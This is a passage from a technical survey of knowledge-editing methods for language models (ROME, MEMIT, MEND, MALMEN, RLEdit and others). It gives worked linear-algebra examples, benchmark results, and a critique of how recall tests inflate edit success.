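The earlier two-dimensional example shows what the compromise costs. As before, the matrix $W_0$ is the identity, the key $(1, 1)$ should give $(3, 1)$, and $C_0$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The gap is $R = (2, 0)$, and

$$C_0 + k_*k_*^T = \begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \left(C_0 + k_*k_*^T\right)^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

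Multiplying out gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{9}&\tfrac{4}{9}\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.22&0.89\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

| | Before | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the edited key (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2.11, 1) |
| Output for the common key (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | (1.22, 0) |
| Output for the rarer key (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | (0.89, 1) |
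| Weighted disturbance of old outputs | 0 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on the new fact | 4 | 0 | 0.79 |

MEMIT covers just over half of the distance to the new value and causes less than a third of ROME's disturbance. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, give the general rule for a single request. MEMIT writes the share

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = k_*^TC_0^{-1}k_*$$

of the planned change. Here $\rho = 1.25$, so the share is 0.556 and the first coordinate moves by 1.11 instead of 2. ROME's formula divides by $\rho$ where MEMIT's divides by $1 + \rho$. For one fact in one layer, a MEMIT edit is therefore a scaled-down ROME edit. A key in a direction that is rare in ordinary text has a large $\rho$, and MEMIT writes almost all of its change. For a common direction, it writes less.

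### Spreading the change over layers

Causal tracing in GPT-J pointed to a range of MLP layers, 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits all six. It works in this order:

1. For each fact $i$, gradient descent finds a target $z_i$ for the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 8. With this state in place, the model should give the new object. Meng and colleagues limit the change to three quarters of the length of the original hidden state.
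2. At layer 3, the method reads off the keys and measures how far each hidden state $h_i^L$ after the last edited layer $L$ (here 8) still is from its target. It assigns layer $l$ the share
$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$
3. It applies the formula for $\Delta$ to that layer, runs the edited model again to update the keys and gaps, and moves up one layer.

Layer 3 receives a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. MEMIT remeasures the gap at each layer because changing one layer alters the input to every later one. If an early layer falls short of its share, later layers can make up some of the difference.

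Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity, and that editing late MLP layers or attention layers gave considerably worse results. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) separated the effect of spreading edits across layers from the effect of MEMIT's formula. With only one edited layer, MEMIT handled batches of 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2-7B and 4,096 in GPT-J. With larger batches, spreading the edits helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2.

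The equal division has little theory behind it. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each layer's share with a target computed for that layer alone. The further a layer was from the last one, the more the two differed in direction. Inserting only the first layer's share raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1, while inserting the target computed for that layer raised it by nearly 1. This comparison is partly unfair, because a sixth of the change isn't supposed to produce the answer alone. The paper's better evidence is that updating only the first and last layers, each with its own target, improved MEMIT and three related editors when they applied several batches of edits in succession.

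### Ten thousand edits

Meng and colleagues first tested MEMIT on 10,000 true facts from zsRE, using GPT-J and the strict scoring rule.

| Method | Efficacy | Rephrasings | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

MEMIT wrote nearly all the facts into the model and left its accuracy on unrelated questions almost unchanged. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, destroyed that accuracy. After editing with MEND, the model got fewer of the facts right than before. MEMIT had similar results on LLaMA-7B. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 95.1% efficacy, 89.5% on rephrasings and 47.8% specificity, compared with 49.2% specificity before editing.

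Meng and colleagues tested the methods on CounterFact's false facts, increasing the number of edits in steps from 1 to 10,000. ROME did well up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade at 32. MEND declined rapidly from 6 edits and lost all efficacy before 1,000. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity, which is consistent with ROME's exact constraint. The scores at 10,000 edits, by the lenient rule, were as follows:

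| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

ROME's three scores of about 50% are what a model would get by choosing at random between the old answer and the new one. MEND has high specificity because it changed almost nothing. Fine-tuning had the highest efficacy, but the model could no longer write normal text. MEMIT had the best balance, though its specificity was still almost ten points below the unedited model's. This loss shows up on CounterFact's neighbouring prompts but barely on zsRE's randomly chosen questions.

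Two smaller demonstrations used real updates. MEMIT inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J with 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation. It also raised the model's accuracy in naming the constellations of 289 stars from 53% to 86%.

### Interference within a batch

The lenient rule makes the CounterFact figures look better than what a user would experience. In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 10,000 simultaneous edits on newer models, using the strict rule and putting five unrelated tokens in front of each prompt. MEMIT's efficacy was 93.8% on LLaMA3-8B and 90.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, but 62.1% on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights and 25.0% on LLaMA2-7B. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

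Dai and colleagues trace the losses to interference between facts. When a batch update is applied to one fact's key, the output is a mixture of the changes planned for all the facts, weighted by how much each fact's key overlaps with that one. This does little harm if facts with similar keys need similar changes, but MEMIT computes each target separately, so nothing ensures that they do. Their editor, EAMET, adjusts the targets so that facts with similar keys have similar targets, and it reached 89.1% on LLaMA2-7B.

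Several facts about the same person are the extreme case. Because the key comes from the subject, "John Smith plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" have the same key but need different values. A matrix can return only one value for each key, and the least-squares solution aims at the average of the two. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) tested batches in which every fact had the same subject. Efficacy dropped sharply with two facts and was below 50% with ten. With 100 facts in GPT-J, it was 27%, compared with 100% when all the subjects were different. Computing one joint value for all the facts about a subject raised the 27% to 51%. Updating a politician's office, party and residence together would cause the same problem, but CounterFact does not reveal it because its subjects are distinct.

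### Running times

Meng and colleagues also timed 10,000 edits of GPT-J on one graphics processor.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| MEND | 98 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 29 minutes |
| MEMIT | 7.44 hours |
| ROME | 12.29 hours |

MEND's time excludes the training of its hypernetwork. MEMIT took 6.54 hours to find the targets and 0.90 hours to write them into the weights. The targets do not depend on each other, so several processors could compute them in parallel. ROME must finish each edit before it starts the next.

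These times also leave out the one-time estimation of $C_0$. The original procedure processes about 44 million tokens per edited layer and takes 36 hours for GPT-J, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The formula requires only enough independent keys to make the matrix invertible, about 16,400 for GPT-J. Twice that number gave nearly the same editing scores as the full 44 million, while Llama-2-7B needed about ten times its minimum. Gupta, Lu and colleagues did not test whether the smaller sample protects the model's general abilities as well.

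### One objective with a hard or a soft constraint

In the 10,000-edit tests, MEMIT differed from ROME in that it tolerated small errors, spread the change over several layers, and computed all edits together. Gupta and colleagues showed that the first difference matters least. Both methods minimise the disturbance to old outputs while storing new ones. ROME requires the output to match the new value exactly, while MEMIT adds the error on the new value to the quantity it minimises. Giving that error more weight moves MEMIT towards ROME. In the worked example, a tenfold weight brings the output to 2.85 and a hundredfold weight brings it to 2.98, approaching ROME's 3 as the weight increases.

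The hard constraint also has a batched form, which Gupta and colleagues named EMMET. It uses one Lagrange multiplier for each new fact, and solving for them gives

$$\Delta = R\left(K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1\right)^{-1}K_1^TC_0^{-1}$$

For a single fact, EMMET's formula is the same as ROME's. For batches of up to 10,000 facts, EMMET performed much like MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact edits would do less damage to other abilities, but both methods harmed Llama-2 to a similar degree on four language tasks. They suggest that exactness brings little benefit because the key is only an average over several contexts.

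There is a simpler explanation for much of the similarity. The matrix that EMMET has to invert becomes numerically unstable for large batches, so Gupta and colleagues added $\alpha I$ to it, with $\alpha = 0.1$. By a standard matrix identity,

$$R\left(K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1 + \alpha I\right)^{-1}K_1^TC_0^{-1} = RK_1^T\left(\alpha C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is MEMIT's formula with a tenth of the weight on the old associations. The stabilised EMMET therefore has a soft constraint too. This also explains the finding that EMMET needed a larger preservation weight than MEMIT to reach the same peak performance.

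Batching thus explains much of MEMIT's large lead over ROME at 10,000 edits. MEMIT computed every edit from the original model and produced one new version, while ROME changed the model 10,000 times. The test does not show that a model would still work after thousands of successive MEMIT updates. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both batched and one-at-a-time editing on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. A single batch of 10,000 edits remained effective, but when they used MEMIT to edit one fact at a time, both the edits and the model's general language ability broke down after about 2,000 edits.

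## How does MEND learn to make edits?

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) uses a small hypernetwork, which Mitchell and colleagues train on many example edits until it produces good weight changes for new ones. ROME and MEMIT instead calculate each weight change from a formula.

The hypernetwork starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. For each weight, the gradient shows how much a small change would raise or lower the error on the new answer. Updating the weights with the raw gradient has the usual weaknesses of fine-tuning on a single example, so the hypernetwork transforms the gradient into a change meant to have fewer side effects.

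### KnowledgeEditor, the forerunner

De Cao and colleagues built KnowledgeEditor before MEND. It uses a recurrent network that reads the edit request (the question, the old answer and the new one) and outputs an offset and a mask that scales the entries of the gradient up or down. A version that ignored the gradient learned far too slowly.

MEND is trained to keep the edited model's output probabilities close to the original ones. "Fast Model Editing at Scale" also tests a variant that limits the size of the weight change instead. In question answering, that variant still produced the new answer 99.1% of the time, but the model kept only 46.7% of its other answers, compared with 98.7% when the limit was on outputs. A small difference in weights is therefore poor evidence that two versions behave alike.

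KnowledgeEditor worked on models with 110 to 139 million weights, but Mitchell and colleagues measured its success rate at 0 to 4% on models with 2.7 to 11 billion. They suspect that turning the text of a request into weight changes is too hard, and that the editor should work directly from the gradient.

### Splitting the gradient

The gradient for a $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries. In some large models $d \approx 10{,}000$, so the gradient for a single matrix has 100 million entries. Even a linear hypernetwork that took all of these as input and produced only a rank-one change would need $2d^3$ weights, or two trillion.

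MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. Let $u$ be the vector that enters the matrix $W$, let $z = Wu$ be the output, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $z$, which indicates how the output should move. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output entry $z_i$, in proportion to $u_j$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^T$$

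The two vectors contain all the information in the matrix.

| For $d = 10{,}000$ | Full gradient | The vectors $u$ and $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the hypernetwork takes in | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Weights in a linear hypernetwork with a rank-one output | 2 trillion | 400 million |

MEND reduces the last figure further by replacing each large matrix in the hypernetwork with a product of two thin ones.

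The outer product is the gradient for only one token. A prompt and its answer have many tokens, so MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the resulting outer products. The final change can have a rank of 10 or even 100, so a MEND edit usually lacks the rank-one pattern of a ROME edit.

The two-dimensional example from the ROME section shows what the hypernetwork can improve. There, the input $(1, 1)$ gives the output $(1, 1)$ and should give $(3, 1)$. With half the squared error as the loss, $\delta = (-2, 0)$, and a gradient step of size 0.5 gives

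$$W - 0.5\,\delta u^T = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This fixes the edited input, but the outputs for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both change by 1, even though the first direction is much more common in ordinary text. ROME protected the common direction by using $(0.25, 1)$ in place of $u$. A hypernetwork that made the same substitution and rescaled $\delta$ would reproduce ROME's edit exactly. MEND has to learn from examples which directions to protect.

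### Making an edit

MEND makes an edit in four steps:

1. It runs the prompt and the new answer through the model and saves the input $u$ of every matrix it will edit.
2. It computes the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the new answer, and works backwards through the model to obtain $\delta$ at each of these matrices.
3. It rescales $u$ and $\delta$, joins them into one vector, and feeds this to the hypernetwork, which returns replacements $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$.
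4. It changes all the selected matrices at once, using a learned step size $\alpha$ for each layer and summing over tokens:

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\sum_{\text{tokens}} \tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^T$$

Mitchell and colleagues edit both MLP matrices in each of the last three layers of GPT models, well above the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally change. Matrices of the same shape share one hypernetwork, with a small adjustment for each layer. Editing attention matrices instead of MLP matrices lowered edit success on GPT-J from 0.88 to 0.54.

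The hypernetwork consists of two stages, each of which adds a correction to its input. Leaving out the layer-specific adjustments, and writing $x$ for the joined vector, the two stages are

$$h = x + \sigma(U_1V_1x + b), \qquad g(x) = h + \sigma(U_2V_2h)$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. Before training, $U_1$, $U_2$ and the corrections are all zero, so the hypernetwork returns its input unchanged. This is the identity initialisation. Training thus begins with an ordinary gradient step on rescaled vectors, which is already a rough edit.

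Mitchell and colleagues removed these features one at a time from an editor for distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million weights. Replacing the identity initialization with a random one lowered edit success from 0.86 to 0.27. Removing the rescaling lowered it to 0.02, because the raw inputs can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. On zsRE questions with BART-base (139 million weights), the same removals lowered edit success by only a few points. Giving every matrix its own hypernetwork did not raise edit success on either task.

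### The training loss

Each training example contains an edit request, a rephrasing and an unrelated prompt. One zsRE example asks "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?", with the answer "South America". The rephrasing is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", and the unrelated prompt is about a character in the television series *EastEnders*. The new answers need not be true; in another example, Ursula K. Le Guin was born in Addis Ababa.

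At each step, MEND applies its edit using the original request and then scores the edited model on the other two prompts:

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = 0.1\left(-\log p_{\tilde{\theta}}(y' \mid x')\right) + \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde{\theta}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\right)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\tilde{\theta}$ are the weights before and after the edit, $x'$ and $y'$ are the rephrased prompt and its new answer, and $x_{\text{loc}}$ is the unrelated prompt. The first term rewards generalisation, and the second penalises any shift in the model's other predictions. Training adjusts the hypernetwork and the step sizes, and each new example starts from the unedited model. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion weights.

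The editor learns from examples, so its quality depends on how closely they resemble the edits it will later make. On zsRE with GPT-2 XL, a MEND editor trained on Wikipedia passages gave the new answer to 65.3% of rephrased questions, compared with 99.3% for one trained on zsRE.

### Results for single edits and small batches

Mitchell and colleagues report edit success, the share of correct new answers over the original prompt and its rephrasings, by the strict rule.

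| Method | GPT-J (6B) | T5-XL (2.8B) | T5-XXL (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with a divergence penalty | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

MEND was the only method that did well on all three models, though it barely beat fine-tuning on the largest. It also did the least damage to GPT-J's general text prediction. The two T5 models answered zsRE questions. Each GPT-J edit instead taught the model a ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, so the GPT-J figure doesn't measure fact editing. The "rephrasing" in that test was the same passage with part of its beginning cut off.

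The unrelated prompts used to train MEND were chosen at random, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they were too easy. After an edit naming Opel as the maker of the Astra, a T5 model with 770 million weights still named Ford as the maker of the Mustang, but it now named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf.

CounterFact's neighbouring prompts test for this error, and MEND's specificity on them was only 37.9% in the comparison with ROME on GPT-2 XL. Training MEND on CounterFact raised generalisation from 65.4% to 97.0% but lowered specificity to 5.5%.

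MEND makes several edits at once by adding up their separate weight changes. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on BART-base, training the editor for each batch size. The last column gives the results for Editable Neural Networks, an earlier method by Sinitsin and colleagues.

| Edits in the batch | MEND | Editable Neural Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
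| 75 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

At 125 edits, MEND lost a third of them, and by 10,000 on GPT-J it had stopped working, as the MEMIT comparison showed.

### Why a learned editor weakens

Each step of MEND's training starts from the same unedited model, so the hypernetwork fits the inputs and gradients of that version. Every later edit moves the weights further from those used in training. In this sense, a MEND editor is tied to a model version, much as an audit is.

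Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to correct a small T5 model's answer about India's prime minister and then its answer about Britain's, and both corrections held. But Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, put the practical limit for hypernetwork editors at around 100 edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used MEND to edit GPT-J one fact from CounterFact at a time. The model forgot earlier edits almost at once, and its scores on four standard language tasks dropped suddenly.

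Li and colleagues wrote 8,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B in 400 successive batches, with and without retraining the hypernetwork before each new edit. The final model gave none of the new answers in either case, although retraining raised the time per fact from about one second to six. A mismatch between the editor and the model, which retraining is meant to correct, is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Earlier edits may already have damaged the model too badly for a newly trained editor to help, or the retraining may have been too short.

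### MALMEN: larger batches

One response is to write more facts before the editor goes out of date. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) introduced MALMEN, an editor that keeps MEND's hypernetwork but combines edits differently.

Adding up weight changes goes wrong when edits overlap. Suppose ten facts share the same key and each needs the output to move by 1. Ten separate changes, added together, move it by 10. MALMEN first works out the change in output $d_j = S_ju_j$ that each separate weight change $S_j$ would cause for its own key $u_j$. With these keys as the columns of $U$ and the output changes as the columns of $D$, it then finds the single weight change that best fits them all:

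$$S^* = DU^T\left(UU^T + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

In the example, this moves the output by about 1 if $\lambda$ is small. The formula is the same as MEMIT's, except that $\lambda I$ replaces $C_0$, the statistics of the old keys. MALMEN therefore treats all directions alike in this step and relies on the hypernetwork's training to protect old answers.

Tan and colleagues isolated the effect of this step by making 512 edits to a small GPT-2 model. Adding up the changes gave 52.2% efficacy, while combining them with the least-squares formula gave 99.7%. They also reorganised the training computation so that memory use grows slowly with the number of edits. When used to write 8,192 zsRE facts into GPT-J, MALMEN reached 99.7% efficacy and 92.8% on rephrasings. MALMEN took 12.25 hours, including training, to write 16,384 facts, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT.

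Edits made with MALMEN still don't carry over to the reversed question. A model edited to name Paris as the capital of France may fail when asked which country has Paris as its capital. MALMEN's better formula for combining a batch of edits also doesn't prepare the editor for a model that has already changed.

### Training on sequences of edits

RLEdit, by Li and colleagues, changes the training instead. The hypernetwork makes a long series of edits to one model, and each edit starts from the weights that the previous one left behind. Only at the end of the series does the training adjust the hypernetwork, using the total loss. Apart from a discount factor, this total is

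$$\sum_t\left(L_t + \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\mu^{t-i}L_i + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\right)$$

$L_t$ combines the loss on a rephrasing of fact $t$ with the divergence on an unrelated prompt, as in MEND. The second term covers the previous $k$ facts again, with less weight on older ones, and the third penalizes large weight changes $\Delta_t$. RLEdit measures the divergence from the original model at every step, so it also penalizes small shifts that add up over many edits. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, in which the state is the weights and the next fact, the action is the weight change, and the reward is the negative loss.

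After the 8,000 zsRE facts in batches of 20, efficacy was as follows:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND, retrained | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 | 46.6 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 84.4 | 71.1 |

RLEdit took about 0.22 seconds per fact, including training. Adding its training procedure to MEND and MALMEN improved both, which suggests the gain comes more from training on sequences than from the network's design.

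*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second hypernetwork that chooses which layers to change for each fact. On 8,000 zsRE facts applied one at a time to Llama-3-8B, its efficacy was 82.1%, compared with 81.4% for RLEdit, and its specificity was 48.4%, compared with 42.7%. The choice of layers mainly affected how well the edits left other knowledge intact. When the layers were chosen at random, specificity fell to between 30 and 34%, while efficacy was still 80 to 81%.

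Inserting false facts was much harder. On CounterFact, under the strict rule, HiEdit's efficacy was 31.7% and its generalisation 22.4%. Its specificity was 10.8%, about half the unedited model's 21.7%. Wang and colleagues still found HiEdit the best of the editors they compared under this rule, so the high zsRE scores are weak evidence of how well editors handle edits that contradict what a model has learned.

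Damage to neighbouring answers is also a problem outside these two datasets. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, tested four editors on models that answer questions about medical images. The gradient-based editors, a group that includes MEND, often carried a correction over to similar cases but severely disrupted previously correct answers.

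Other recent work leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) trained hypernetworks with up to 2.8 billion weights to take facts as input and generate an adapter, a small set of matrices that an operator adds to the model. Performance improved predictably with the size of the hypernetwork, and improved more with the size of the model that received the adapter. They distinguish this from model editing because they train the system on a fixed body of facts and do not test later corrections. For an auditor, adding an adapter still creates a new version of the model, even though the original weights stay the same.

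## Does an edited model really hold the new fact?

The measures so far test whether an edited model recalls the new answer when asked the edited question or a rewording of it. Someone who learns that the United Kingdom has a new prime minister can also work out who the prime minister's spouse now is, but edited models usually fail questions like this. Even on plain recall, they score much lower when they generate answers as they would in ordinary use, though newer editing methods have narrowed the gap.

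### What should follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the term "ripple effects" for the other facts that an edit should change. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits, each with around 20 test questions. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also handle:

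- **Logical consequences**, including the reversed statement. Asked for Carminowe's sibling, it should name Prince.
- **Facts about the new object.** The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- **Facts that lead to the edited subject.** Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so Carminowe is now a sibling of that company's founder.
- **Other names for the subject**, such as Prince Roger Nelson.

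Two further criteria check facts that should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of fact. Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting when questions used another name for the subject, but much lower on questions about the logical consequences of an edit. On those, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

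A prompt that begins with "Nicholas Carminowe" does not produce the key for "Prince" that ROME edited, so the edit fails on reversed statements, as it did in the Space Needle example.

The models could draw many of these conclusions when the prompt contained the new fact. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and stated the fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA-7B and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX.

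### A worked chain

MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, asks questions that take two to four facts to answer. One of its edits replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as head of the UK government:

| Question | Before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is that person's spouse? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
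| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |

The edit changes only the first fact. The model has to supply the second from what it learned in training, and Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall.

The test used 1,868 questions that each depend on a chain of facts, built from real changes between 2021 and 2023. After a ROME edit, GPT-J always recalled the new fact, and in 97.7% of cases it could recall every fact in the chain. It answered only 0.3% of the chained questions correctly, even though each was asked in three wordings and one correct reply was enough to pass. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning raised this to 11.3%. After a MEND edit, it answered 16.0% without that prompt and 38.2% with it.

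When an edited model fails, it often gives something other than the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures on their benchmark by LLaMA-7B after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, said something like "unknown" in 45%, and produced a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. If that pattern holds, an edited model might still name Carrie Johnson, but it would more often decline to answer or name someone else.

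Unedited GPT-J answered 34.3% of the same questions correctly, judged by the old facts. Comparing edited models with this figure is somewhat unfair to editing, because the unedited model may have memorised the old chained answers directly. For example, many news articles state that Carrie Johnson is married to the prime minister, so a model would not need to combine two facts to answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspect such memorisation in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, because the unedited models they tested answered some chained questions correctly while getting the underlying single fact wrong.

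Zhong and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and keeping the edits in a searchable list. In their method, MeLLo, the model splits the question into steps and checks each step against the list. GPT-J correctly answered 85.9% of the real-change questions when the list held one question's edit, and 30.7% when it held the edits for all 1,868. GPT-3.5, a larger model, correctly answered 85.5% with the full list.

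### How the usual tests inflated recall

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) questioned the recall scores in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and used editing methods to correct each model's wrong answers. They then compared results on the usual editing test with results on ordinary question answering.

The usual test relies on teacher forcing, a training technique in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, not from its own output. For example, the answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which we can treat as three tokens for simplicity. A model that would have said "Albert Einstein" gets the first token wrong. The evaluator then inserts "Wilhelm" and asks for the next token. The model may well get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right and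 score two out of three.

Teacher forcing also limits the evaluation to the number of tokens in the correct answer, so anything the model would have added afterwards doesn't lower its score.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each choice on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
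| With a task instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the answer as right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model writes until it stops by itself | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last change lowered scores the most. Some edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it over and over. Others went on to contradict it. One answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Such answers are of little use to the person asking, but they are weaker evidence that the model lacks the new fact than an answer that is wrong from the start.

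Across six editors and three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, average success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% under the usual test to 38.9% under the realistic one. (The study's headline figure of 38.5% is for Llama-2 alone.) GRACE and WISE, which store new facts in added modules, lower this average, and GRACE never reached 2%. ROME and MEMIT scored between 55% and 69% on QAEdit and between 80% and 89% on CounterFact. MEND, tested on two of the models, scored 33% and 54% on QAEdit. A single ROME or MEMIT edit therefore works more often than not, but far less reliably than the earlier papers suggested.

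Results were much worse when Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another to the same model. Under realistic testing, models edited with ROME or MEMIT retained at most 0.2% of the corrections, and those edited with MEND retained none. The six editors averaged 9.3%, mostly because a fine-tuning method, FT-M, averaged 40.5%. Teacher forcing cannot explain this failure, because ROME scored no more than 11.4% even under the usual test, which uses it. MEMIT did best when all 1,000 corrections were written in a single batch, but it still scored below 30% on Llama-3-8B. Its high scores for 10,000 edits came from more lenient tests.

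Other researchers have since adopted similar tests. *EtCon* (2025) has a second model judge complete answers, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adds free generation to its evaluation because teacher forcing overstates how usable an edit is.

Free generation needs careful scoring too. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) checked the common practice of searching the generated text for the expected answer. In one example, the model was asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. It wrote about his career and then mentioned that he was born in Rome, which matched the expected answer by accident. The scoring rule can also change how editors rank. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first of four editors under the lenient rule and last under a token-by-token version of the strict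 one.

### When the old fact comes back

An edit can pass these tests and still fail when the prompt mentions the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this "superficial editing". They edited Llama-3-8B to name Donald Trump as US president, and it completed "The President of the United States is" correctly. When they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words, the model went back to Biden.

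They tried three kinds of opening: a question like this one, the old answer repeated several times, and a short Wikipedia summary about it. With the Wikipedia text, the old answer returned in 55% of cases after ROME edits, 53% after MEMIT edits and 35% after MEND edits. It returned in 73% of cases after edits with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT designed to disturb stored knowledge less.

Xie and colleagues kept only test prompts that had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND revert to the old answer, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary prompts. Every opening also concerns the old answer, so in some of the reversals the model may be copying from the prompt. The figures still show that such prompts are easy to construct, and that prompts found with one editor often work against another.

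Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to two causes. The added text weakened the new fact's signal at the subject token in early layers, and certain attention heads in later layers, which ROME and MEMIT do not change, carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. This fits the earlier evidence that an edit adds a strong new signal and leaves much of the old record in place.

### Edits to code models

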